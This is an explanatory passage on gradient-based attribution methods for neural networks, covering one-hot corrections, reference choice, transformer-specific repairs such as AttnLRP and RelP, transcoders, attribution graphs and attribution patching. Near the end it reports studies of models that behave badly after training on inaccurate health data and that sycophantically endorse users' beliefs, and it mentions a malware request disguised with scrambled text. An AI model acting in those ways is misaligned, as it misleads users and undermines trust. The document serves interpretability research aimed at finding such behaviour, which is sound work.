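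Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found a further problem with gradients for one-hot inputs. The four numbers always sum to 1, so the training data contain no information about what the output should be when they sum to anything else. The gradient nevertheless includes the effect of changing the sum. To remove this effect, they subtract the mean of the four gradients at each position. Here is an example for a position where the letter is A:

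| | A | C | G | T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrected gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction lowers the score of A from 5 to 1. The original 5 is unreliable because the uncorrected score can change while the predictions stay the same. For example, adding the term −6 × (sum of the four inputs − 1) to the network's output changes no predictions, because the term is zero for every real sequence. But it lowers each gradient by 6, to (−1, −3, −2, −2), so the uncorrected score of A becomes −1. The corrected gradients are still (1, −1, 0, 0).

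Changing the reference also gives the corrected score. If each letter has a reference value of 1/4, the four products of gradient and difference from the reference add up to 5 − 4 = 1. So the correction compares A with the average of the four letters instead of with an empty position.

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on artificial sequences in which they had planted known patterns. It consistently brought the maps closer to those patterns for all four gradient-based methods they tried. At 20–40% of positions, the uncorrected gradient pointed more than 30° away from the directions that keep the sum at 1, and at 5–15% it pointed more than 60° away. They recommend always applying the correction, though they note that its effect can be subtle and that it does not remove other kinds of noise. Real sequences contain no mixtures such as half A and half C either, so even the corrected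 gradient describes changes that were absent from the training data. Replacing one letter at a time and running the network again avoids this problem, because every input is then a real sequence.

### A test with known equations

In the Lorenz-63 study by Higgs and colleagues, the physics-based reference answers make it possible to test the scores themselves. The state of the system consists of three numbers, and the network predicts them 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The reference answers start from the true derivative of each future value with respect to each present one. Higgs and colleagues put these derivatives into the formulas of three families of methods:

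| Reference answer calculated from the physics | Methods it matches |
|---|---|
| True derivative | Gradient |
| True derivative × present value | Gradient × Input, LRP |
| True derivative averaged along a path from a chosen reference × difference from that reference | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

At 500 sampled states, each family agreed best with its own reference answer. With one variant of LRP left out, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The gap was smaller for signs, which agreed 90–100% of the time with matching answers and 65–76% with mismatched ones. Higgs and colleagues also compared the methods with each other and found that the plain gradient's signed scores were almost uncorrelated with those of the Gradient × Input family (−0.08 to 0.02).

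These results do not show whether Gradient × Input is more or less accurate than the other methods. Each reference answer uses the same formula as the methods it matches, so close agreement mainly shows that the network has learned the true derivatives. Comparing the three families does not isolate the effect of the reference either, because Integrated Gradients also averages the gradient. Higgs and colleagues standardised the network's inputs, which makes zero the mean state, and they also used the mean state as the reference for Integrated Gradients. If they applied Gradient × Input to the standardised inputs, it had the same reference as Integrated Gradients, and the two methods differed only in the averaging. In the system's original coordinates, zero would be a poor reference because the system never visits that state.

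In another comparison, Higgs and colleagues changed only the reference, keeping the network and the method the same. The states of the Lorenz system form a butterfly shape with two lobes. With the mean state as the reference, Integrated Gradients scored the two lobes in much the same way. When they moved the reference to the far edge of the left lobe, scores nearby fell almost to zero and scores on the right lobe grew.

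The scores matched the physics least well inside the lobes, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even with the wrong derivatives. Accurate forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the network's scores reflect the real system.

### Choosing and reporting a reference

The choice of reference should depend on the question. Higgs and colleagues describe a climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, whose network estimated the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a zero reference, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C and were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference, the scores explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period and highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans.

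Sarpong and Commey list other common references, including the population mean, samples from the training data, a blurred image and a paraphrase of a sentence. For language models, researchers also use a corrupted version of the prompt. Tan instead proposes the input that makes the network's class probabilities as even as possible. This addresses a weakness of black images, which aren't neutral for a classifier that distinguishes black images from white ones. But the probabilities may also be even because an input contains strong evidence for several classes, so even probabilities do not guarantee that the features are absent.

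Replacing zero with another reference can also make the product's scores sum to the wrong total. The two-unit network f = h₁ + 2h₂ from earlier has an output of 7 and a gradient of (2, −1) at the input (4, 1). With (1, 1) as the reference, the scores are 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The output at the reference is 5, so the scores should sum to 7 − 5 = 2. Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0), which has the correct sum, so it is the safer choice with a nonzero reference unless the reference is close to the input or the network is nearly linear.

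Sarpong and Commey, and Higgs and colleagues, recommend reporting the reference together with the scores. In the temperature example, a reader can interpret "−50 compared with 20 °C" without knowing which scale the model uses, but not "−10" or "+25.6". It is best to give the reference in its original units and describe any scaling, because "zero" could mean a black pixel, a grey one or an average patient. It is also useful to report the model's output at the reference, since the scores are meant to explain how the example's output differs from it. Repeating the calculation with a second plausible reference shows which scores depend on the choice.

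## Why does the plain product fail in transformers, and how is it repaired?

In most of the examples so far, a feature was a single number, such as the brightness of a pixel. A *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, receives text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and successive layers update these lists. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Gradient × Input can explain one of these logits, but it gives a separate product for every number in every embedding, and the products rarely add up to the logit.

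### One score per token

The simplest way to get one score per token is to add up its products, keeping their signs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, define the method this way, as the dot product of a token's embedding and its gradient. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, use the L2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared products. The two can rank tokens quite differently:

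| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Products | Signed sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (3, 5) | (6, −5) | 1 | 7.8 |
| B | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.8 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−2, −2) | −4 | 2.8 |

The norm ranks A first, although A's products almost cancel. It also gives B and C the same score, although B raises the output and C lowers it. Because the norm removes the signs, the scores can no longer add up to the output.

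The norm also depends on the choice of axes. For an embedding of (1, 1) and a gradient of (1, −1), the products are 1 and −1, so the sum is 0 and the norm is 1.41. Rotating both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The sum is still 0, but the norm is now 0 too. A model could store its embeddings in rotated coordinates and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing any output, so a score that changes with the rotation partly reflects an arbitrary choice.

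Signed sums are also easy to combine. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, studied which words help a language model predict a reader's brain activity. They computed token scores for five models of one to two billion parameters, using Gradient × Input among other methods, and added the scores of the tokens in each word. They note that adding scores suits Integrated Gradients especially well because it preserves that method's completeness. The plain product lacks completeness in these models.

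Modarressi and colleagues evaluated a new method by comparing it with the norm. On film reviews, their method's token ranking had an average correlation of 0.77 with the norm in BERT, an older language model, compared with −0.11 for raw attention weights combined across layers. This shows that the two methods agree, but any error that the product makes in a transformer also affects the norm.

### Normalisation and multiplication

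By Euler's relation, the scores add up to the output only if the output grows in proportion to the input. Several parts of a transformer don't meet this condition.

*Root-mean-square normalisation* divides every number in a vector by the vector's typical size r:

y_i = x_i / r, with r = √((x₁² + … + x_N²)/N).

(Real models add a tiny constant ε under the root and multiply the result by learned weights.) Doubling the vector also doubles r, so the output stays the same. The layer has degree 0, so the scores at its input must sum to zero.

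For the vector (3, 4), r is 3.54 and the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Raising x₁ increases both the numerator and r, while raising x₂ increases only r. The gradient of the first output is (0.181, −0.136), which gives scores of 0.54 and −0.54. Treating r as a constant makes the layer linear and gives scores of 0.85 and 0, which sum to the output.

Holding r constant, however, credits each output only to the number it came from and ignores how the other numbers affect it through r. Setting x₂ to zero would lower r and raise the first output to 1.41, a removal effect of −0.57. The plain product's score of −0.54 is close to that, while the repaired score is 0. For x₁, the removal effect is 0.85, the same as the repaired score.

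*LayerNorm*, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean, causes the same problem. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove that the total score below the layer is ε/(ε + variance) times the total above it. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about a millionth of the total is left.

How much this affects the token scores depends on the model's design. BERT normalises each token's embedding before any other step, so a signed sum taken just before that step is almost exactly zero for every token, whatever the text. In models such as Llama, a *residual connection* carries the embedding past the first normalisation and adds it back afterwards, so the token scores don't vanish, but their total still has no fixed relation to the logit.

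Multiplying two signals has the opposite effect, making the scores add up to twice the output, as with x₁x₂ earlier. For a·b with a = 3 and b = 4, the output is 12 and each score is also 12. Both scores are correct as removal effects, because setting either signal to zero loses the whole 12, but they are twice as large as they should be as shares of the output. Halving them gives 6 and 6, which is also the Shapley split with a zero reference.

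Many recent models multiply signals in their feed-forward layers. A *gated layer* computes two weighted sums of the same vector, g and u, and returns SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) is a smooth relative of the ReLU equal to g times the sigmoid of g. At g = 1 and u = 2, the sigmoid is 0.731 and the output is 1.46. The plain product scores g at 1.86 and u at 1.46, for a total of 3.32, more than twice the output. Treating the sigmoid as a constant lowers the score of g to 1.46, and halving both scores then gives 0.73 each, which sums to the output.

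### Attention

*Attention* is the step in which tokens exchange information. To update a token, the layer computes a *query* from that token, and a *key* and a *value* from every token it may read. The dot product of the query and a key measures how well they match. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values. The tokens therefore affect this average through both their values and the weights.

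In a minimal example, the layer reads two tokens with the numbers 1 and −1. Each number is both the key and the value for its token, and the query is 1. The matching scores are 1 and −1, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762.

| | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| Same, with the weights held fixed | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
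| Removal effect | 1.031 | 0.031 | 0.762 | – |

The plain product's total is too high by 0.84, twice the covariance of 0.42 between the matching scores and the values. The covariance enters once through the keys and once through the query. Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this result and point out that the covariance is unlikely to be zero in practice, because the matching scores and the values depend on the same tokens.

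Holding the weights fixed repairs the sum, but in this example the plain product is closer to the effect of removing each token. Setting the second token to zero removes its contribution of −0.119, but it also lowers the first token's weight from 0.881 to 0.731, so the output barely changes. The fixed-weight method leaves out this change in weight. Removing one token at a time is called *leave-one-out*, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements of this kind.

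### Changing the backward pass

The repairs don't change the model's output. The program runs the model normally and stores the intermediate values. It then computes the gradient from the logit back to the embeddings, but treats certain factors as constants or halves certain terms. Finally, it multiplies this modified gradient by the embeddings and adds up the products for each token. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies such scores to forecasting models, writes the procedure as the input times a modified gradient.

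Three sets of rules differ in what they change:

| Part of the model | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size r in normalisation | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Attention weights | fixed | receive half the score | fixed |
| Activation function | ordinary slope | output divided by input | output divided by input |
| Gated layers | no rule | halved | halved |

Ali and colleagues call their approach conservative because it conserves the total score from layer to layer. A PyTorch implementation calls `detach()` on the attention weights and the normalising factor, then applies ordinary Gradient × Input. This is at least as fast as the plain method because the program computes fewer gradients.

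They checked the sums on two trained transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits cut into patches. With the plain product on the digits, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output, so images with higher outputs tended to have lower totals. With the conservative rules, the sums followed the output closely on both models. Biases probably explain the small gaps that remained. Arras and colleagues suggest testing an LRP implementation by setting all biases to zero and checking that the token scores add up to the logit.

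According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. This omission breaks conservation. Some models apply the encoding only to the queries and keys. In those models, position receives no score if the attention weights are held fixed, even when word order decides the prediction.

### What fixed attention weights hide

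When the attention weights are treated as constants, the scores measure what the value vectors contributed to the output, but not what determined the weights. Suppose someone asks a model how high an expedition climbed in 1922, and the year in the question directs attention to the right sentence of an article. The year may matter a great deal for the answer, but it gets no credit for its effect on the weights. In the two-token example, the query's score is 0, although the output would fall from 0.762 to 0 without the query.

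Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send part of the score through the attention weights. In the two-token example, this works as follows:

1. The output consists of 0.881 from the first token and −0.119 from the second. Each part is a weight times a value, so half of it goes to the value and half to the weight.
2. The weights now hold 0.440 and −0.060. The softmax passes these on by its own Gradient × Input rule, s_i(R_i − p_i ΣR), where s_i is the matching score, p_i the weight and R_i the score that the weight holds. Both matching scores receive 0.105.
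3. Each matching score is a query times a key, so it is halved again. The keys receive 0.052 each and the query receives 0.105 in total.

Adding the shares from values and keys gives 0.493 for the first token, −0.007 for the second and 0.105 for the query. The query now gets some credit, but much less than the effect of removing it.

The scores sum to 0.591 instead of 0.762, because the softmax absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, since it returns equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Some earlier methods passed the full score back through the softmax to its inputs. A matching score of zero can then receive a nonzero score, and the next step divides by that matching score. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on the language model LLaMA 2-7b, the token scores reached about ±10¹⁵, compared with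 a range of −4 to 4 for AttnLRP.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) again treats attention weights as fixed and adds the rules for activation functions and gates. Its scores, like those of Ali and colleagues, therefore miss any effect a token has through the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the rules on a model's internal components, not on its input tokens, and found smaller gains for attention outputs than elsewhere. They suggest that attention may need more careful rules.

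### Do the repaired scores find the right tokens?

Ali and colleagues started with a text made entirely of "unknown" placeholders and restored the original tokens in order of score, highest first. If the scores are good, the probability of the correct class rises early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. The table shows this area for four of the seven text datasets.

| Method | IMDB (film reviews) | SST-2 (film reviews) | Emotion in tweets | Hate in tweets |
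|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.640 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

Holding both factors constant gave the best result on all seven text datasets and both graph datasets. Most of the gain came from doing this for the normalisation factor. Holding only the attention weights constant helped less, and it made the result slightly worse on IMDB. This fits the two-token example, where doing so made the scores worse at predicting the effect of removing a token. The plain product was still far better than a random order, so its ranking can be useful even when its total is wrong.

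In larger models the plain product did much worse. Achtibat and colleagues set token embeddings to zero, once starting with the lowest scores and once with the highest, and measured the area between the two logit curves. They ran this test on LLaMA 2-7b, using film reviews and next-word prediction on Wikipedia. They also gave Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test in which people have marked the answer in the text, and counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer.

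| Method | LLaMA 2: reviews | LLaMA 2: Wikipedia | Mixtral: answer found | Flan-T5: answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% | 3% |
| Gradient × Input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

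On LLaMA 2, the plain product was barely better than random. Achtibat and colleagues blame noisy gradients, which can change sharply between similar inputs in deep networks. An incorrect total can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients is complete and still did much worse than AttnLRP. (They approximated its integral with only 20 steps, which may have been too few.)

AttnLRP's advantage over the conservative rules came only partly from its attention rules. Using those alone raised the LLaMA 2 scores from 1.72 to 2.09 and from 7.85 to 9.49, about half of the total gain. The rest probably came from halving the gates, since LLaMA 2 otherwise differs from a standard transformer mainly in its gated layers. Mixtral also has gated layers, as well as a softmax that decides which of several subnetworks process each token. Ali and colleagues had no rules for either, so Achtibat and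 colleagues extended Ali's method by holding the gates fixed. The 50% for Mixtral is partly a result of that extension.

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than the blanking test. They measure how well the scores match the marked answer, but a model may also need the question and the surrounding text, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. A method that ignored the model and just found answers would do very well. The blanking test does measure the model's response, although the model was never trained on embeddings of zero.

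For images, AttnLRP also needs a rule that gives more weight to contributions with the same sign as a unit's output, and the user must tune how much more. On a vision transformer, adding this rule to the method of Ali and colleagues raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19, so the treatment of attention made little difference there.

### Use in language models and translation

Ali and colleagues used their scores to look for gender bias in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, after it had been trained to classify film reviews. They scored each word's contribution to the difference between the positive and negative outputs, then compared the scores of the names in the reviews. Male and female names had similar distributions. According to the scores, "lee" and "barry" were among the names that contributed most to a positive classification, and "saddam hussein" and "castro"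 were among those that contributed most to a negative one. This approach doesn't require artificial sentences with the names swapped, but the scores alone don't show how swapping names would change the output.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the RelP rules to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They explained the activation of individual units in the feed-forward layers, rather than a logit, and scored every input token for each unit. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a unit's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, tokens further back in the text received more of the score. RelP blocks the paths through queries and keys, so these scores leave out any token that only influenced the attention weights. Arora and colleagues also excluded the beginning-of-text marker.

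In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions from one translation model could help another. They computed how much each source word contributed to each translated word in two trained models, Marian-MT and mBART. They then fed these scores into the attention layers of a smaller model as it learned to translate from German, French and Arabic into English. If the scores captured how the trained model linked the words, the smaller model's translations should improve.

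Attention weights, a method that blanks out value vectors, and Layer Gradient × Activation gave the largest and most consistent improvements. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave smaller and less consistent ones. The test favours scores that resemble attention weights, because the scores enter the smaller model at its attention weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce the scores, and it reproduced attention weights most easily. Methods whose highest scores were easier to reproduce also improved translation more. The researchers computed the scores from the finished translation, so the smaller model had information that a translator wouldn't have.

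Layer Gradient × Activation did well even though it is the same product as Input × Gradient, taken at a hidden layer instead of at the embeddings. Multiplying by the gradient therefore does not explain why Input × Gradient was less useful here. A more likely reason is that the gradient at the embeddings has passed back through more normalisations, attention steps and activation functions.

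## How do fixed weights between a language model's internal features become scores for one prompt?

Gradient × Input can be applied at a hidden layer by using the layer's activations in place of the input. It then measures how much one step of the calculation contributed to a later one. The units of a feed-forward layer, called *neurons*, are often hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the layer with *internal features*. Each feature is active on only a few tokens and often matches a recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames. For one type of internal feature, the score is a fixed weight multiplied by an activation, as in a linear model.

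### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace a feed-forward layer with a *transcoder*, a wider network that they train to give the same output. Feature i of a transcoder has the activation

z_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i),

where x is the token's vector as it enters the layer and e_i is the feature's *input direction*. The output of the transcoder is the sum of z_i d_i over all features, plus a constant, where d_i is the feature's *output direction*. Training minimises the squared difference from the real layer's output plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

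The contribution of feature i to feature j in a later layer follows in three steps:

1. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the token's vector. The vector that reaches the later layer is therefore a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers before it.
2. One term of this sum is z_i d_i.
3. Feature j computes the dot product of the whole vector with its input direction e_j. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the term z_i d_i contributes z_i (d_i·e_j).

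The activation z_i depends on the prompt, but the dot product d_i·e_j, called the *virtual weight*, depends only on the trained transcoders. If the output direction is (1, 2) and the input direction is (3, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 = 1 for every prompt. The earlier feature then contributes 4 × 1 = 4 on a prompt where its activation is 4, and 0 on a prompt where its activation is 0.

Multiplying the virtual weight by z_i is Gradient × Input with a constant gradient, because the virtual weight is the derivative of feature j's weighted sum with respect to z_i along the direct path. The score also equals how much that weighted sum falls when the contribution is removed, but the activation of feature j may fall by a different amount. For example, if the weighted sum is 3, removing a contribution of 4 lowers it to −1, but the activation falls only from 3 to 0.

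Without a transcoder, the product doesn't split this way. *Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), the more common source of internal features, learn to reconstruct a layer's activations rather than imitate the layer. The layer's neurons still lie between one set of SAE features and the next, and their slopes change with the prompt. A transcoder has the nonlinearity inside its features, so the direct path between features involves only addition.

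The fixed weight is useful because a score for one prompt applies only to that prompt. Suppose a Polish-surname feature contributes to a later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from the score whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, but we can use the virtual weights to find every feature that could contribute. Dunefsky and colleagues do the same with tokens by taking the dot product of a feature's input direction with every token embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could identify it as a surname feature without running the model on any text.

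In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random SAE features showed an interpretable pattern. Even when features are interpretable, the virtual weights come from the transcoders, so they describe the language model only as well as the transcoders imitate it.

### Attribution graphs

The direct path stays at one token. A feature can contribute to a feature at another token only through attention, so the weight between them depends on the prompt. An attention head multiplies each vector it copies by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight. Suppose the matrix swaps the two numbers of a vector. The output direction (1, 2) becomes (2, 1), and its dot product with (3, −1) is 5. If the attention weight is 0.3, an activation of 4 contributes 4 × 0.3 × 5 = 6. On a prompt where the attention weight is 0.1, the same activation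 contributes 2.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combine both kinds of path in an *attribution graph* for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings and the most likely next tokens. The score on each connection is the activation of the earlier feature times a weight that adds up all the direct and attention paths between the two. To make these paths linear, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values for the prompt. The score then has these parts:

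| Part of the score | Same for every prompt? |
|---|---|
| Activation of the earlier feature | no |
| Directions of the two features | yes |
| Matrices of the attention heads | yes |
| Attention weights | no |
| Size r that normalisation divides by | no |

In a model with normalisation, even the direct path therefore depends slightly on the prompt. If r is 2, the contribution of 4 becomes 2. Normalisation divides all direct contributions to one feature at one token by the same r, so their ranking doesn't change. Attention weights can change the ranking because they differ from token to token.

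In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) write the prompt-dependent part as a matrix J between the two directions, d_i and e_j. The score is then z_i (d_i·J e_j). If J leaves e_j unchanged, the score is the activation z_i times the virtual weight d_i·e_j.

Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can add to the output of their own feed-forward layer and every later one. Each feature has one output direction per layer, and the virtual weight between two features uses the sum of the earlier feature's output directions for the layers between them. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. For one prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

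The transcoders' errors also appear as nodes, so the contributions add up to each feature's weighted sum (apart from any constant). When these errors weren't added back, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model in only half of the test prompts. But the graph doesn't explain what produces an error node. In a prompt that disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled words, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

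The graphs can still lead to specific, testable claims. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, while the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. (Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.)

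Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The correlation between these effects and the influence according to the graph, counting all paths, was 0.72. This is encouraging, but they also held attention fixed during the removals, so the test could not detect effects through attention. They also point out that with attention fixed, the direct connections are almost certain to pass. It is more important to test whether changing one feature affects a second and, through it, a third. In a separate check, they made the same change in the original model and in its substitute. The two responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

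Holding attention fixed also leaves out the reason for some answers. When the model picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Explaining the attention weights would require scoring pairs of features, one from each token, because each matching score is a product of a query and a key. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) has since introduced a tracing method that aims to explain why each head attends where it does.

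Other groups have built similar tools. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* also uses transcoders, together with SAEs, to make the connections linear. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for any model with trained transcoders and lets the user set features to chosen values to check the result.

Attribution graphs can also use the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. For ADAG, Arora and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by the modified gradient from RelP, and keep the neurons for which this product is above 0.5% of the summed output logits. This avoids reconstruction errors, but the gradients have to be recomputed for each prompt. ADAG also automatically groups neurons that respond to similar tokens and affect the output in similar ways. For questions such as "What is the capital of the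 state containing Dallas?", it found groups for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin", similar to those earlier researchers had found by hand.

### Large weights between features that are never active together

Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, but it can be hard to read the model's general workings from them. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a feature that promotes the names of games, they found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

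They attribute this to *interference*. A model has far more features than there are numbers in a token's vector, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Any two features whose directions overlap have a nonzero virtual weight, even if they are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights (beyond the 99.9999th percentile) connected features that were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these pairs may be active together in text outside the sample.

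In the small example, let source A be the feature with output direction (1, 2) and a virtual weight of 1. Source B has output direction (2, −3), so its virtual weight is 6 + 3 = 9. These are the activations on four tokens:

| Token | Source A | Source B | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By weight, B is nine times as important as A. But on tokens 3 and 4, other features lower the later feature's input by more than the 9 that B adds, so that feature stays off and B never affects its activation.

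Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA). Writing V for the virtual weight, a_i for the activation of the source and a_j for that of the later feature, they compute

TWERA = V × (average of a_j a_i) / (average of a_j).

For A, this gives 1 × (2×4 + 6×2)/(2 + 6) = 2.5. For B, it gives 0 because B and the later feature are never active together. A simpler version averages V × a_i over all tokens, counting the product as zero on tokens where the later feature is off. This gives 1.5 for A and 0 for B.

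With TWERA, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But TWERA averages the per-example scores V × a_i and counts tokens more heavily when the later feature is strongly active on them, so it depends on the dataset. Removing token 2 would raise A's score from 2.5 to 4 without changing any weight. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object to this dependence, and Ameisen and colleagues report that many extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA. A virtual weight of 0.1 gives a score of 5 if the source feature has an activation of 50 whenever the later feature is active.

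TWERA also misses inhibition. If B's weight were −9, B might be what keeps the later feature off on tokens 3 and 4, but B's TWERA would still be 0, the same as for harmless interference. This matters because Ameisen and colleagues found features for "can't answer" that known names switch off. Explaining why a model invents an answer requires knowing what suppressed those features.

WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, avoids averaging over a dataset. It keeps only weights that are far larger than the others for the same feature and uses them to predict which tokens activate that feature. It then runs the model on those tokens and discards any that don't activate it. This check is important because selecting weights by size alone wouldn't remove the large unused weights that Ameisen and colleagues found. WeightLens matched or exceeded existing methods at describing features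 that respond to particular tokens, but it can't describe features that depend on context.

Another solution is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had a positive weight to features for sums ending in 5.

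### Attribution patching

Changing an internal component is a more direct way to find out what it does. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the first run with one component set to its value from the second. The resulting drop in the model's output score for "Paris" relative to "Rome" is a removal effect with the second prompt as the reference, but measuring it takes a separate run for every component.

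*Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects at once. For a component with value h on the first prompt and h′ on the second, the score is

(h − h′) × gradient of the output with respect to h,

with the gradient taken on the first prompt. If h is a vector, the score is the sum of the products. For example, if h is 5, h′ is 2 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated drop is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that this is Gradient × Input, which interpretability researchers rediscovered and renamed.

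The second prompt is often a better reference than zero because h′ is a value the model actually produces. Using it also narrows what the scores explain, because anything the two prompts share, such as the request for a capital, tends to cancel in h − h′. The scores then explain why the model outputs "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not why it outputs a city at all.

### Tracing misaligned answers to internal features

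At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a similar product to look for the causes of bad answers. They used an SAE with about two million features, too many to test one at a time. Their reference was the average activation over many prompts. With a for the model's activations at a token, ā for the average, d for a feature's output direction and g for the gradient of the loss on a given answer, the score is

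−(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d).

The loss is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, so a positive score means that moving the feature to its average level should make the answer less likely.

For each prompt, they took a bad answer and a good one from the same model and subtracted the good answer's scores from the bad answer's. The activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so only the gradients differ. Suppose a feature is 2 above its average and the gradient along its direction is −0.5 for the bad answer and +0.2 for the good one. The scores are then 1 and −0.4, a difference of 1.4. They averaged these differences over tokens and prompts and selected the 100 features with the largest averages.

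In the first case study, training on inaccurate health information had made a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. They then *steered* models with each selected feature, adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both cases, attribution found more features that changed the behaviour than did choosing the 100 features whose activations differed most between the bad model and a good one.

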